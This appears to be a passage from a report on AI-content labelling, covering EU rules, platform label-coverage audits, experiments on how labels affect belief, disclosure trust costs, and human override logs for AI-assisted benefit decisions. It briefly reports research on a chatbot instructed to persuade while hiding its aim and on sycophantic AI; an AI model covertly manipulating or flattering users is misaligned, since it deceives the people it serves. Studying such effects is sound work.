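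Publishers who can be sued or lose readers have a reason to get things right, and this argument from responsibility holds for a newspaper with a reputation to protect. But review costs the publisher money on every article, while an error harms it only if someone notices. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to say that a person reviewed the text, because they can then avoid a label that might put readers off.

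Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, shows how easily a company can claim editorial responsibility. Tobitt summarises an investigation by the news site Futurism, which found that the network had published a huge number of AI-generated articles under fake names. The company admitted that some of its contributors were not real, and said that human editors now review and approve articles and are responsible for doing so. Futurism reported that the network's sites still appeared to publish fully AI-generated pieces, including personal essays, under bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team". The editors may well have approved all of these pieces, but readers cannot know what that approval involved.

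There is some evidence that a label on a reviewed text could mislead readers, and a bare "AI" icon on a carefully edited article might well do so. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) compared ways of showing readers how people and AI had worked together on a news article, and found that written disclosures were the least effective. An alternative, a timeline of who did what, made the AI's contribution to mainly human-written articles seem larger.

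This is an argument for a better label, though, not for removing it. One notice tested in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) said that AI had drafted substantial parts of an article and that human editors had reviewed the final version. *Business Insider* has published AI-generated stories, overseen by human editors, under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk", according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* (2026). Many readers seem to want to be told that AI was used even when a person was involved. In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), 24 of 34 participants wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news. The sample was small, and the paper also warns that badly designed disclosures can backfire.

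If the council wrote "AI drafted this article and a benefits officer checked it" above the rent article, readers could tell it from one a person wrote, but they would still have to trust the council that the officer had checked it.

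## How much AI content carries a label

A missing label is informative only if most AI content is labeled. Label coverage is the share of the AI-generated content that should be labeled that actually is. If a platform hosts 200 AI-made videos that need a label and 80 have one, its coverage is 40%.

Platforms can also make the opposite mistake by putting an AI label on authentic content, or on content that AI changed too little to count. Coverage doesn't measure this error. A platform that put an AI label on every post would have perfect coverage, but its labels wouldn't help readers distinguish AI content from authentic content.

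Labels are easy to count, but calculating coverage, the share of AI content that carries a label, also requires knowing how much content is AI-made, and nobody has a full list. Providers usually don't know where people posted what their tools generated, and platforms often don't know how people made what they posted. Researchers have worked around this by uploading their own AI content, asking experts to judge real posts, running detection software, or collecting examples from the news. Each method produces a different denominator, so the coverage figures differ too.

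### What platforms are expected to label

The AI Act's labelling duty exempts people who act in a purely personal capacity. Someone who makes a realistic video of a flooded city for fun and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it. Whether such posts carry a label therefore depends largely on the platforms and on the Digital Services Act (DSA).

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", for instance to elections, public security or fundamental rights. Article 35(1)(k) lists two optional measures, which are prominent markings on deceptively realistic content and a function that lets users label their own posts. However, the European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that platforms clearly label deepfakes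 and keep the labels when users reshare the content.

The DSA doesn't specify what a label should look like, how platforms should detect AI content, or what they should do about wrong labels, so platforms have written their own rules. In August 2026, Instagram required creators to label photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not images, while X let users add a label but didn't require one. Many smaller platforms may do less. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had explicit rules on AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that only 18 of the 40 used labels.

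Platforms must submit the reasons for their moderation decisions to the DSA Transparency Database, a public EU database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found that it has no filter for labelling decisions by the four platforms they studied. It does have a filter for "synthetic media", but only Instagram and X seem to use it, and only Instagram's data allow a meaningful breakdown. From January 2025 to September 2026, 9.31% of Instagram's entries concerned synthetic media, and in 99.97% of those cases Instagram had removed the content or made it less visible. These figures show that Instagram often acts against AI content, but not how much of it Instagram labels. Even a complete count of labels wouldn't give the share of AI content that is labelled, because the total amount of AI content would still be unknown.

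### Uploading known AI content

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported the first large test of labelling that used content the testers had generated themselves, so they knew every file was AI-made. They published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, and 169 of them (33%) got a label. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the videos made with its in-app tool.

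In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues then ran a smaller test with more generators on 21 September.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
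| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Much of the variation in March came from incompatible metadata. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta's generator wrote its AI signal into ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI put theirs in a C2PA record. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only the C2PA record. Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret the more complex kind of C2PA record that Google used. The same picture could therefore get a label on one platform but not another, even though nobody had tampered with it.

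For the September test, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten generators for a hyperrealistic image and a hyperrealistic video of a person walking down the street. Some tools couldn't produce both, so the test used 17 files. The researchers posted these from an empty account with standard settings and checked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube received only the eight videos, which brought the total to 59 uploads. Labels appeared on 36 of them (61%).

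Missing machine-readable signals explain only a few of the failures, because 15 of the 17 files had one and the other two had only a visible watermark. The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads of those 15 files, or 65%. They labelled every upload from Google's Gemini, but only one of seven uploads of the two files from the generator Kling, whose metadata did not follow C2PA. TikTok missed both OpenAI files, which had valid C2PA records, even though it lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods.

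Instagram's labelling seems to have improved, though the evidence is thin. Its rate rose from 14% to 82%, but the two tests used different generators, so the figures aren't directly comparable. In September, Instagram labelled all five files from Meta, Google and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used, but all five showed the same scene. YouTube may have become worse at labelling OpenAI content, since it labelled all of it in March but missed the only OpenAI video it received in September.

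Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts again to see which marks had survived. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals, apart from those that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools can detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. If someone saves a labelled picture from X and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may therefore have little evidence that the picture is AI-generated.

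### Judging real posts

Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 to find out what people encounter there. They used new accounts and searched for 20 keywords. Fifteen were topics on which deception could do serious harm, such as "war", "storm" and "politician", and five were about AI, such as "deepfake".

Among the posts on risky topics, 19% had an AI label on Instagram, 11% on TikTok, 5% on YouTube and 1% on X. These are percentages of all the posts on those topics, so they don't measure how much of the AI content carries a label. X might label very little of its AI content, or the posts it showed for these keywords might contain little AI content.

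To estimate coverage, three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They first judged whether each post contained content generated or manipulated beyond standard editing. They then applied the Commission's criteria for deepfakes from the viewpoint of someone with limited digital literacy watching the post once at normal speed.

The study found 177 generated or manipulated posts, including 75 deepfakes. Of the deepfakes, 43 were among the 400 posts found through risky topics, and 14 of those 43 (33%) carried the platform's AI label. The abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but X and YouTube don't show who added a label, so the count seems to include labels that creators added with the platform's own tool. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

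Labels were more common among posts found through the AI keywords, perhaps because people who tag a video "madewithai" are also willing to label it. Of the 141 posts that the researchers considered AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 58% had either the platform's label or a visible notice in the picture. Some of these labels and notices are easy to miss. In 14 of the 31 posts with a visible notice, the notice was only a small Gemini sign in the corner. About 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

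The main change since 2025 is that platforms now add many of the labels themselves. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by the research organisation AI Forensics, found that 58% of AI content on TikTok had no label in one collection and 41% had none in another. On Instagram, 3 of 13 AI posts had a label. The audit found only one label that the platform had added itself. In the 2026 data, creators added only about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. The two audits chose their posts differently, so they can't be used to measure how much coverage has risen, but the shift towards automatic labels is too large to be explained by the sampling.

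### How reliable is the 33%?

The sample has only 43 deepfakes, so from sampling error alone, the true share that carry a label could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 47%. The figures for individual platforms, which range from 20% to 50% for AI content and deepfakes on risky topics, are based on even fewer posts.

The researchers also had to decide what was AI-made by looking at it. After a trial round of 50 posts, two of them independently coded each remaining post. They agreed 83% of the time on whether a post was generated or manipulated and 84% of the time on whether it was a deepfake. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.68 for both questions. That is decent for such a difficult task but leaves plenty of borderline cases. The researchers settled all disagreements by discussion, though the answers they agreed on were not necessarily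 right.

Two people can also agree and both be wrong, and because the researchers counted a post as AI only if they saw clear signs, they probably missed the most convincing fakes. This could bias the 33% in either direction. True coverage is lower if skilled deceivers remove the marks that platforms look for, but higher if platforms often detect marks in videos that look flawless to a person.

The sample isn't representative of the platforms because it depends on the keywords and on what the recommendation systems showed to new accounts, and it leaves out deepfakes that platforms had already removed. The audit also took place before the December deadline for older generators to mark their output, so coverage may have improved since. Rijsbosch and colleagues don't present their results as a test of legal compliance, and an unlabelled deepfake in their sample is not necessarily a violation.

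### Why uploads and real posts give different figures

The 61% from the uploads and the 33% from real posts are compatible because they measure different things. An upload test measures whether a platform recognises new AI content with its marks intact and no help from the creator, while a sample of real posts measures what reaches viewers after people have edited, screen-recorded and reposted the content, and some have disclosed that they used AI.

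A platform that recognises every intact mark would score 100% in an upload test. But if 70% of the AI posts on the platform had lost their marks and no creator disclosed using AI, only 30% of those posts would carry a label.

About half of the AI content that AI Forensics audited on TikTok in 2025 had a label, and creators had added almost all of those labels themselves. In Indicator's test a few months later, also in 2025, the testers left the labelling to TikTok, which failed to label any of the AI content from outside its own app.

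The two methods also weight generators differently. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded two files from Kling and two from Gemini, but people may post far more content from one than from the other. An upload test is therefore a poor way to estimate how much of the AI content in someone's feed has a label, though it is a good way to find faults that a platform could fix, such as failing to read a common type of metadata.

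### Undisclosed AI in advertisements

Researchers studying AI-made political ads in the United States have to collect them from whatever sources they can find. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, identified 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026. More than 70% had no disclaimer. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, puts the share with a disclaimer at 27%.

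The true share of AI ads with a disclaimer is probably lower. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), which covers an earlier count of 164 ads, the group followed news reports, looked for AI visuals in the ads it tracked, and searched for ads with an AI disclaimer. The last method finds only ads that disclose AI. All three methods could easily miss an ad with no disclaimer and a subtle use of AI, such as a generated handshake in place of stock footage. In the October count, about 59 of 220 ads (27%) had a disclaimer. If the group missed another 100 ads and none of them had a disclaimer, the share would fall to 18%.

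Not all of these ads broke a rule. Federal rules don't require political ads to disclose AI, and only 30 states require some kind of disclaimer. The share of labeled ads among those that had to carry a disclaimer could therefore be higher or lower than 27%.

The figure for commercial ads is much more extreme. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI sells detection software, so it benefits from the impression that undisclosed AI is widespread, and software, not people, identified the files as AI. But even if half of the flagged files were false alarms, only about 0.1% of the rest would have disclosed AI. The more serious problem is that not all of the flagged files needed a label. About 70% looked designed to seem real, and the others may have been obvious animations or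 illustrations.

### How likely is an unlabelled post to be AI-made?

Viewers who see no label need to know what share of unlabelled posts is AI-made, especially if they take a missing label as a sign that a post is authentic. That share depends on how much AI content there is and how much of it is labelled.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 250 are AI-made and should all carry a label, and the 750 authentic posts have none. If half of the AI-made posts are labelled, the unlabelled posts are the other 125 and the 750 authentic ones, so 125 of 875, or 14%, are AI-made.

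Now suppose that 600 of the 1,000 posts are AI-made and a third of those 600 carry a label. That leaves 400 unlabelled AI-made posts and 400 authentic ones, so a viewer who took a missing label as proof of authenticity would be wrong about half of the unlabelled posts.

In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are AI-made and *c* is coverage, the share of unlabelled posts that are AI-made is

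*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

Most of the difference between the two examples comes from the amount of AI content. If coverage had stayed at one half while the number of AI-made posts grew from 250 to 600, the AI-made share of unlabelled posts would have risen from 14% to 43%. Coverage would have to reach about 89% to bring that share back to 14%. A platform can therefore label the same proportion of AI content every year while a growing share of its unlabelled posts is AI-made.

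The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the share of unlabelled posts on risky topics that are deepfakes. Its sample of 400 posts on these topics included 29 deepfakes with no label. About 9% of all the posts on these topics carried a label, which suggests that around 364 of the 400 had none. About 8% of the unlabelled posts were therefore deepfakes, or more if the researchers missed some.

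### Authentic content with an AI label

There is much less evidence on wrongly applied labels, and most of it is anecdotal. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) describes users who got an "AI Content" label after minor edits, such as removing a background in the design tool Canva, while Instagram left actual AI images unlabelled. Vít's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, describes "Made with AI" or "AI info" labels on real photographs. These complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people whose photographs get no label have no reason to complain.

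Some of these labels may be defensible, since even a simple edit can change what a picture conveys. But if the software only checks the metadata for a trace of the editing tool, it gives harmless and misleading edits the same label.

The audit provides a tentative upper limit on how often authentic posts are wrongly labelled as AI. The researchers found no clear signs of generation or manipulation in 323 of the 500 posts, but five of those 323 had an AI label. Either the labels were wrong or the researchers had missed AI content. If all five labels were wrong, the rate would be about 1.5%. At that rate, about 11 of the 750 authentic posts in the first example above would be wrongly labelled. Since that example also has 125 correct labels, about one label in 12 would be false. The share of AI-made content among unlabelled posts would barely change.

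Wrong labels could become more common as platforms try to label more AI content. A platform has to infer from the content whether AI made a file that has lost its marks, and it will sometimes be mistaken. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp increase in labels on videos uploaded in the third quarter. They couldn't determine how much of the increase came from better detection and how much from a growing volume of AI videos.

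Creators can dispute YouTube's automatic labels unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or carries valid C2PA metadata, according to Maruccia in *YouTube is cracking down on undisclosed AI videos*. If YouTube published how many creators dispute a label and how many are right, outsiders could start to estimate the rate of wrong labels. The estimate would still leave out creators who never noticed the label or didn't bother to object.

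## What labels change for the people who see them

Even an accurate label on the right post helps people oversee AI only if they notice it, understand it, judge the content better because of it, and then check or contest whatever seems wrong. Researchers have run many experiments on how labels affect people's judgement, but far fewer on whether people then check or contest the content.

### Noticing and understanding a label

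People in experiments usually notice labels because researchers make them hard to miss. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showed participants a card with the EU's "AI generated" label before a conversation with a chatbot and kept a banner on the screen throughout. Of these participants, 97.8% said they remembered the label, but so did 29.5% of those who had never seen one, so memory is only a rough guide. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed a warning by itself for at least five seconds before a video. They caution that real warnings are often subtle and may go unnoticed. For example, many of Instagram's labels appear only in the post's description.

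Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces (*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*). Some faces were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and others had no label. Labels drew attention early, and participants looked at labelled faces more often but for shorter stretches. Their brain responses to real and AI-generated faces were about the same, so they had little reason to reject a wrong label based on the face itself. But wrong labels produced a response that researchers associate with re-evaluation, so participants may have registered some mismatches.

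Readers often take a label to mean more than it does. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* describes two University of Zurich experiments with nearly 2,000 participants. They found headlines with an AI label less credible, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, and assumed that AI had written the whole article. The wording matters too. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people correctly understood "AI Generated" as a statement about origin, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" as signs of intent to mislead.

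### Does a label make an argument less persuasive?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI labels make messages less persuasive, using 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

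The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI-label and no-label groups differed by only 0.11 points (interval −1.73 to 1.96). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message, whether they would share it, or how confident they were in their views. In the AI-label group, 94.6% believed that AI was the author, so disbelief doesn't explain the lack of significant effects.

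The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Compared with a human label, the interval includes a reduction of up to 2.89 points, about 30% of the average persuasive effect. Compared with no label, which is how human-written content would appear under most proposed laws, it includes a reduction of up to 1.73 points, or 18%. The result may not hold for older people, since older participants responded 3.13 points less to the AI label than to the human label (interval 0.46 to 5.80). Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people have firm views, and they described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust.

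*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a survey experiment with a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report.

| Outcome | Effect of the label | Statistically significant? |
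|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy (5-point scale) | −0.163 | Yes |
| Interest in learning more (4-point scale) | −0.096 | Yes |
| Support for the policy (5-point scale) | −0.022 | No |
| Concern about online misinformation (5-point scale) | −0.014 | No |

The fall in perceived accuracy was about 4% of the scale's range. It was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so some of it may have come from unfamiliarity and could fade.

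The two experiments' results on accuracy differ slightly. The British experiment had more than twice as many participants, so it was more likely to detect small effects, and its label named ChatGPT without calling it an expert. The AI label did not significantly change policy support in either experiment, and policy support matters more than accuracy if the worry is manipulation.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found much the same in conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one, and a statistical test ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. A third group saw the same label along with the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

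The likely explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, since 98–99% said so even without the label. They didn't know that someone had instructed it to change their minds. The disclosure combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

An explicit warning doesn't always work, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on AI that tends to tell users what they want to hear. A basic AI disclosure did not significantly change how they saw the system. Warnings about its flattery slightly lowered their trust in it (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations) but had a limited effect on whether its advice swayed them.

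### Misleading pictures and videos

AI labels have clearer effects when a picture is misleading. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI images that fact-checkers or journalists had flagged as misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, labeling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34.

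Every image in those experiments was misleading, so a participant who distrusted everything with a label would have looked like a good judge. Höltervennhoff and colleagues avoided this problem by showing 1,354 people in the EU and the US 24 posts each, half with true claims and half with false ones. True and false claims appeared equally often with AI images and human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all AI images, and one saw labels, a third of which were wrong or missing.

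Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims shown with AI images when the images were labeled, and 82.1% when they weren't. But labels also made participants less likely to believe true claims shown with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. Overall, labels made them very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, instead of thinking harder about it.

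Whether that shortcut is harmful depends on what people usually see. In the experiment, half of the claims with AI images were true, so the label didn't help people tell which claims to believe. If most realistic AI images in someone's feed accompany false claims, distrusting every claim that has one would prevent more mistakes than it causes. The shortcut would become less useful if honest publishers used more AI images.

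*AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that labels on AI-generated science posts made true information seem less credible and false claims seem more credible.

Deepfake videos keep much of their influence even when viewers are bluntly warned that they are fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. The table shows how many judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

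| Experiment | No warning | Specific warning | Had a warning and believed the video was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not tested | 53% (40 of 75) | 54% (28 of 52) |
| 2 | 86% (32 of 37) | 47% (16 of 34) | 45% (21 of 47) |
| 3 | 88% (49 of 56) | 56% (28 of 50) | 50% (15 of 30) |

In the second experiment, the last column includes people who had only read a general warning that deepfakes exist. When noise hid the confession, only 10–12% cited the video as a reason for thinking the official was guilty.

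The warning considerably reduced the video's influence, but about half of the people who knew it was fake still relied on it. The groups were small, and the stories were fictional. A fake confession isn't evidence of guilt or innocence, so the sensible answer was "impossible to say", but some participants may have thought the question was about the story and judged the invented official as they would a character in a film.

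Spearing and colleagues found the same partial effect in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. In a deepfake, a woman accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. The warning lowered participants' belief in his guilt, but they still believed it more than people who had never seen the video. Adding a voiceover that described the woman as a convicted fraudster lowered belief further, but the combination only halved the video's effect.

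The warning in those experiments said that the content was likely false, so it was closer to a harm label than to the AI label that EU law requires. A small "AI" icon in the corner of a video would probably have less effect.

### Do unlabelled posts seem more credible?

If people expect platforms to label everything suspicious, they may trust a post more because it has no label. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, and first described it for fact-checking warnings. It could explain the increased belief in false claims with human-made images. Those images had no AI label because they didn't need one, but participants may have taken the missing label to mean that the platform had found nothing wrong with the post. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest that belief rose because labels drew attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as cropping a photograph or taking it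 out of context.

The evidence is mixed. The Zurich researchers found no such effect for headlines, and in the picture experiment, labels did not make people more likely to believe true claims with human-made images. The effect may occur only with pictures, or it may be too small for some experiments to detect.

It could still matter, because so much AI content has no label. In the third group, participants kept following the labels even though many were wrong, and they believed more false claims that came with AI images than the group with correct labels did. Anyone who wants to deceive viewers therefore has a good reason to remove the marks that would trigger a label.

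Warnings can also damage trust in authentic content. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, 90% of participants who saw a real video without a warning judged the official guilty because of it. This fell to 82% after a general warning about deepfakes, and to 66% after a false warning that the video was fake. Either kind of warning could therefore help an official dismiss a real recorded confession.

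Experiments that show each person a single item may miss effects that depend on comparison. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an older study of Airbnb profiles, in which people trusted profiles supposedly written by AI less, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human writing. Gallegos and colleagues showed each participant one message, but social media users see labelled and unlabelled posts side by side.

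### Checking and contesting

The available evidence suggests that labels slightly reduce people's interest in finding out more. This matters because a label that led people to look for more information could be useful even if it didn't change their minds straight away. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels reduced people's stated likelihood of seeking more information about the post by 0.11 and 0.08 standard deviations. In the British survey, the label reduced interest in learning more about basic income. For a misleading post this may be a good outcome, since people who ignore it won't share it, but they won't have checked it either.

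Disclosing the chatbot's instructions came closer to making readers critical. Participants who saw them argued back more in their minds, judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The label alone didn't produce this backlash. Participants who saw the instructions also wrote slightly more messages to the bot than those who saw no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0). Their views of the campaign were survey answers, and nobody in the experiment had to file a complaint, find out where to send it or wait for a reply.

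### What disclosure costs

People often trust others less after they disclose using AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this effect with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI was used for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure was softened, such as by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, but it fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

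An AI label may lower readers' opinion of the writer more than their opinion of the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which readers thought writers with an AI label were less qualified and had put in less effort, but trusted the quality of the text just as much. This would explain how a label can hurt the sender of an argument without making the argument less persuasive.

Staying silent is risky too, because trust falls further if someone else reveals the AI use. But the chance of discovery has to be high before disclosure is the better choice. Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers trust in a consultant by 16 points and being found out lowers it by 24. The consultant then loses less trust on average by staying silent, unless the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. Most people who use AI for a report or a cover letter can reasonably expect a much lower chance.

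Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of all the reviews and in 35% of those for books about generative AI. Some of these suspicions may be wrong, and Dibia doesn't know how many of the books were written by AI. But Dibia also cites a study of 14,419 self-published novels, in which books with substantial AI text reached top sales ranks and none disclosed it.

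If disclosure is voluntary, the people who label their work may mostly be those who are unusually honest or expect to be caught, and much AI content will circulate without a label. A legal duty to label doesn't remove the loss of trust that labeling causes, but it can spread that loss across competitors and, if enforced, make it riskier to leave the label off.

A 2026 evidence review listed by the Social Science Research Council concluded that labels reduce credibility modestly on average, but that the effects vary widely. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports research in which disclosure lowered the click-through rate of advertisements by 2.23 percentage points, though the drop was smaller when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines. Le (2026) found that consumers considered an advertisement's production process more credible when they felt the advertisement explained AI's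 role clearly. However, even if a clear explanation does better than a vague one, it may still do worse than no disclosure.

### A right to know

Defenders of labels can reply that most of these experiments measure the wrong thing. They can argue that people are entitled to know whether a machine wrote what they are reading, just as they are entitled to know who paid for a political advertisement, even if knowing doesn't change their beliefs. A label that doesn't change how persuasive a text is could still help readers decide what to read and whom to deal with.

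Of the participants who saw labels in the picture experiment, 75.7% said they would like them on real platforms and 13.5% were against. But people may want labels for protection, so this isn't strong evidence for a right to know. A majority (58%) thought the labels had influenced their judgements, and people in the earlier focus groups expected labels to help them avoid deception. Some supporters might change their minds if they learned that labels had made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

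The trust penalty is better evidence that people care about AI use for its own sake. Students who trust a professor less after learning about AI grading evidently consider it relevant, and their trust falls further when the professor is found out, which suggests that people also resent concealment. Students can't easily judge the grades themselves, so it seems reasonable for them to want to know how the professor arrived at them, though a critic could call their reaction prejudice if the grades are just as good.

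Experiments can't establish that people have a right to know, though they can show which information would satisfy that right. A label that tells chatbot users what 98% of them already know adds little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is hidden, so taking a right to know seriously would include disclosing what the sender wants the AI to achieve.

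### From social media posts to official letters

None of the people in these experiments received an official letter or a decision about their own benefits. The grading experiment comes closest, because a professor has power over a student's result, but it measured trust, not whether students found or challenged wrong grades.

These findings might not carry over to the claimant in the benefits office. Someone whose rent depends on a letter will probably read it more carefully than a post in a feed. The claimant also knows things the council may not, such as the date a job ended, and so is more likely to spot an error than a stranger looking at a picture of a distant event. Finally, the claimant can't choose a different council, whereas social media users can scroll past a labelled post.

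These differences could make a label more useful or more harmful. A label reading "Produced with the help of AI" might prompt a claimant to check the figures and ask for a review. It might also convince them that a machine had refused the claim, even if a caseworker made the decision and AI only drafted the letter. The headline experiments suggest this misunderstanding would be common. A claimant who makes this mistake might challenge a correct decision, or give up on challenging a wrong one because there seems to be nobody to talk to.

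A council could test this by randomly assigning claimants to receive a letter with no AI notice, one with the short notice, or one that explains what the system recommended and why. An independent reviewer would then decide which refusals were wrong. If a notice helped, claimants who received it would challenge more of the wrong refusals without challenging many more of the correct ones.

The chatbot experiment gives some reason to expect that the detailed letter would be more useful to the claimant. If the caseworker had accepted the recommendation to refuse, a sentence saying the system had counted earnings from a job after March would have given the claimant a specific mistake to point out.

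## What an override log records

If a claimant points out a specific mistake, someone at the council has to find out how the claim was refused. The override log is the obvious place to look, but how much they learn depends on what the council counts as an override and which details it stores.

### What counts as an override

An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, regardless of how much the reviewer relied on the system. If the system recommends refusal, a caseworker who ignores the recommendation, works through the whole file and also refuses has not overridden it. A caseworker who means to click "refuse" but clicks "award" by accident has made an override.

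Several other actions resemble overrides, and careless logging software may file them all under "human intervention".

| Action | Override? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker corrects a name in the AI-drafted letter | No | The result of the claim stays the same |
| The caseworker leaves the claim undecided | No | There is no decision to compare with the recommendation |
| The caseworker passes the claim to a senior colleague | Not yet | The colleague's decision may be an override |
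| A manager stops the system after a run of odd refusals | No | This stops further recommendations but decides no claim |
| A tribunal awards the benefit after the council refused it | No | The tribunal reverses the council's decision, not the recommendation |

A caseworker who refers every doubtful refusal to a senior colleague may never override the system, even if the colleague finds that half of those refusals are wrong. If the log doesn't record referrals, only the colleague will be credited with catching the errors. Appeals need their own entry because they can count for or against the reviewer. For example, if the system recommended an award, the caseworker refused it, and a tribunal then granted it, the tribunal's decision matches the system's recommendation and counts against the caseworker.

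The AI Act makes some of the same distinctions. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, one point covers deciding not to use a system and disregarding, overriding or reversing its output, and another covers interrupting the system with a "stop" button or something similar. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a classification of compliance gaps, treats disregarding, overriding and reversing as three abilities that an organisation must provide independently. This makes sense because software might let a caseworker override a refusal before the letter goes out but not reverse it afterwards.

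### When nobody acts

Suppose the council can choose between two designs. In one, no refusal goes out until a caseworker signs it. In the other, every recommended refusal goes out after 48 hours unless a caseworker stops it. Baum and Laux call the caseworker a gate in the first design and a switch in the second. They point out that an older scale of automation lists these arrangements as neighbouring levels, as if the machine just had slightly more authority in one of them.

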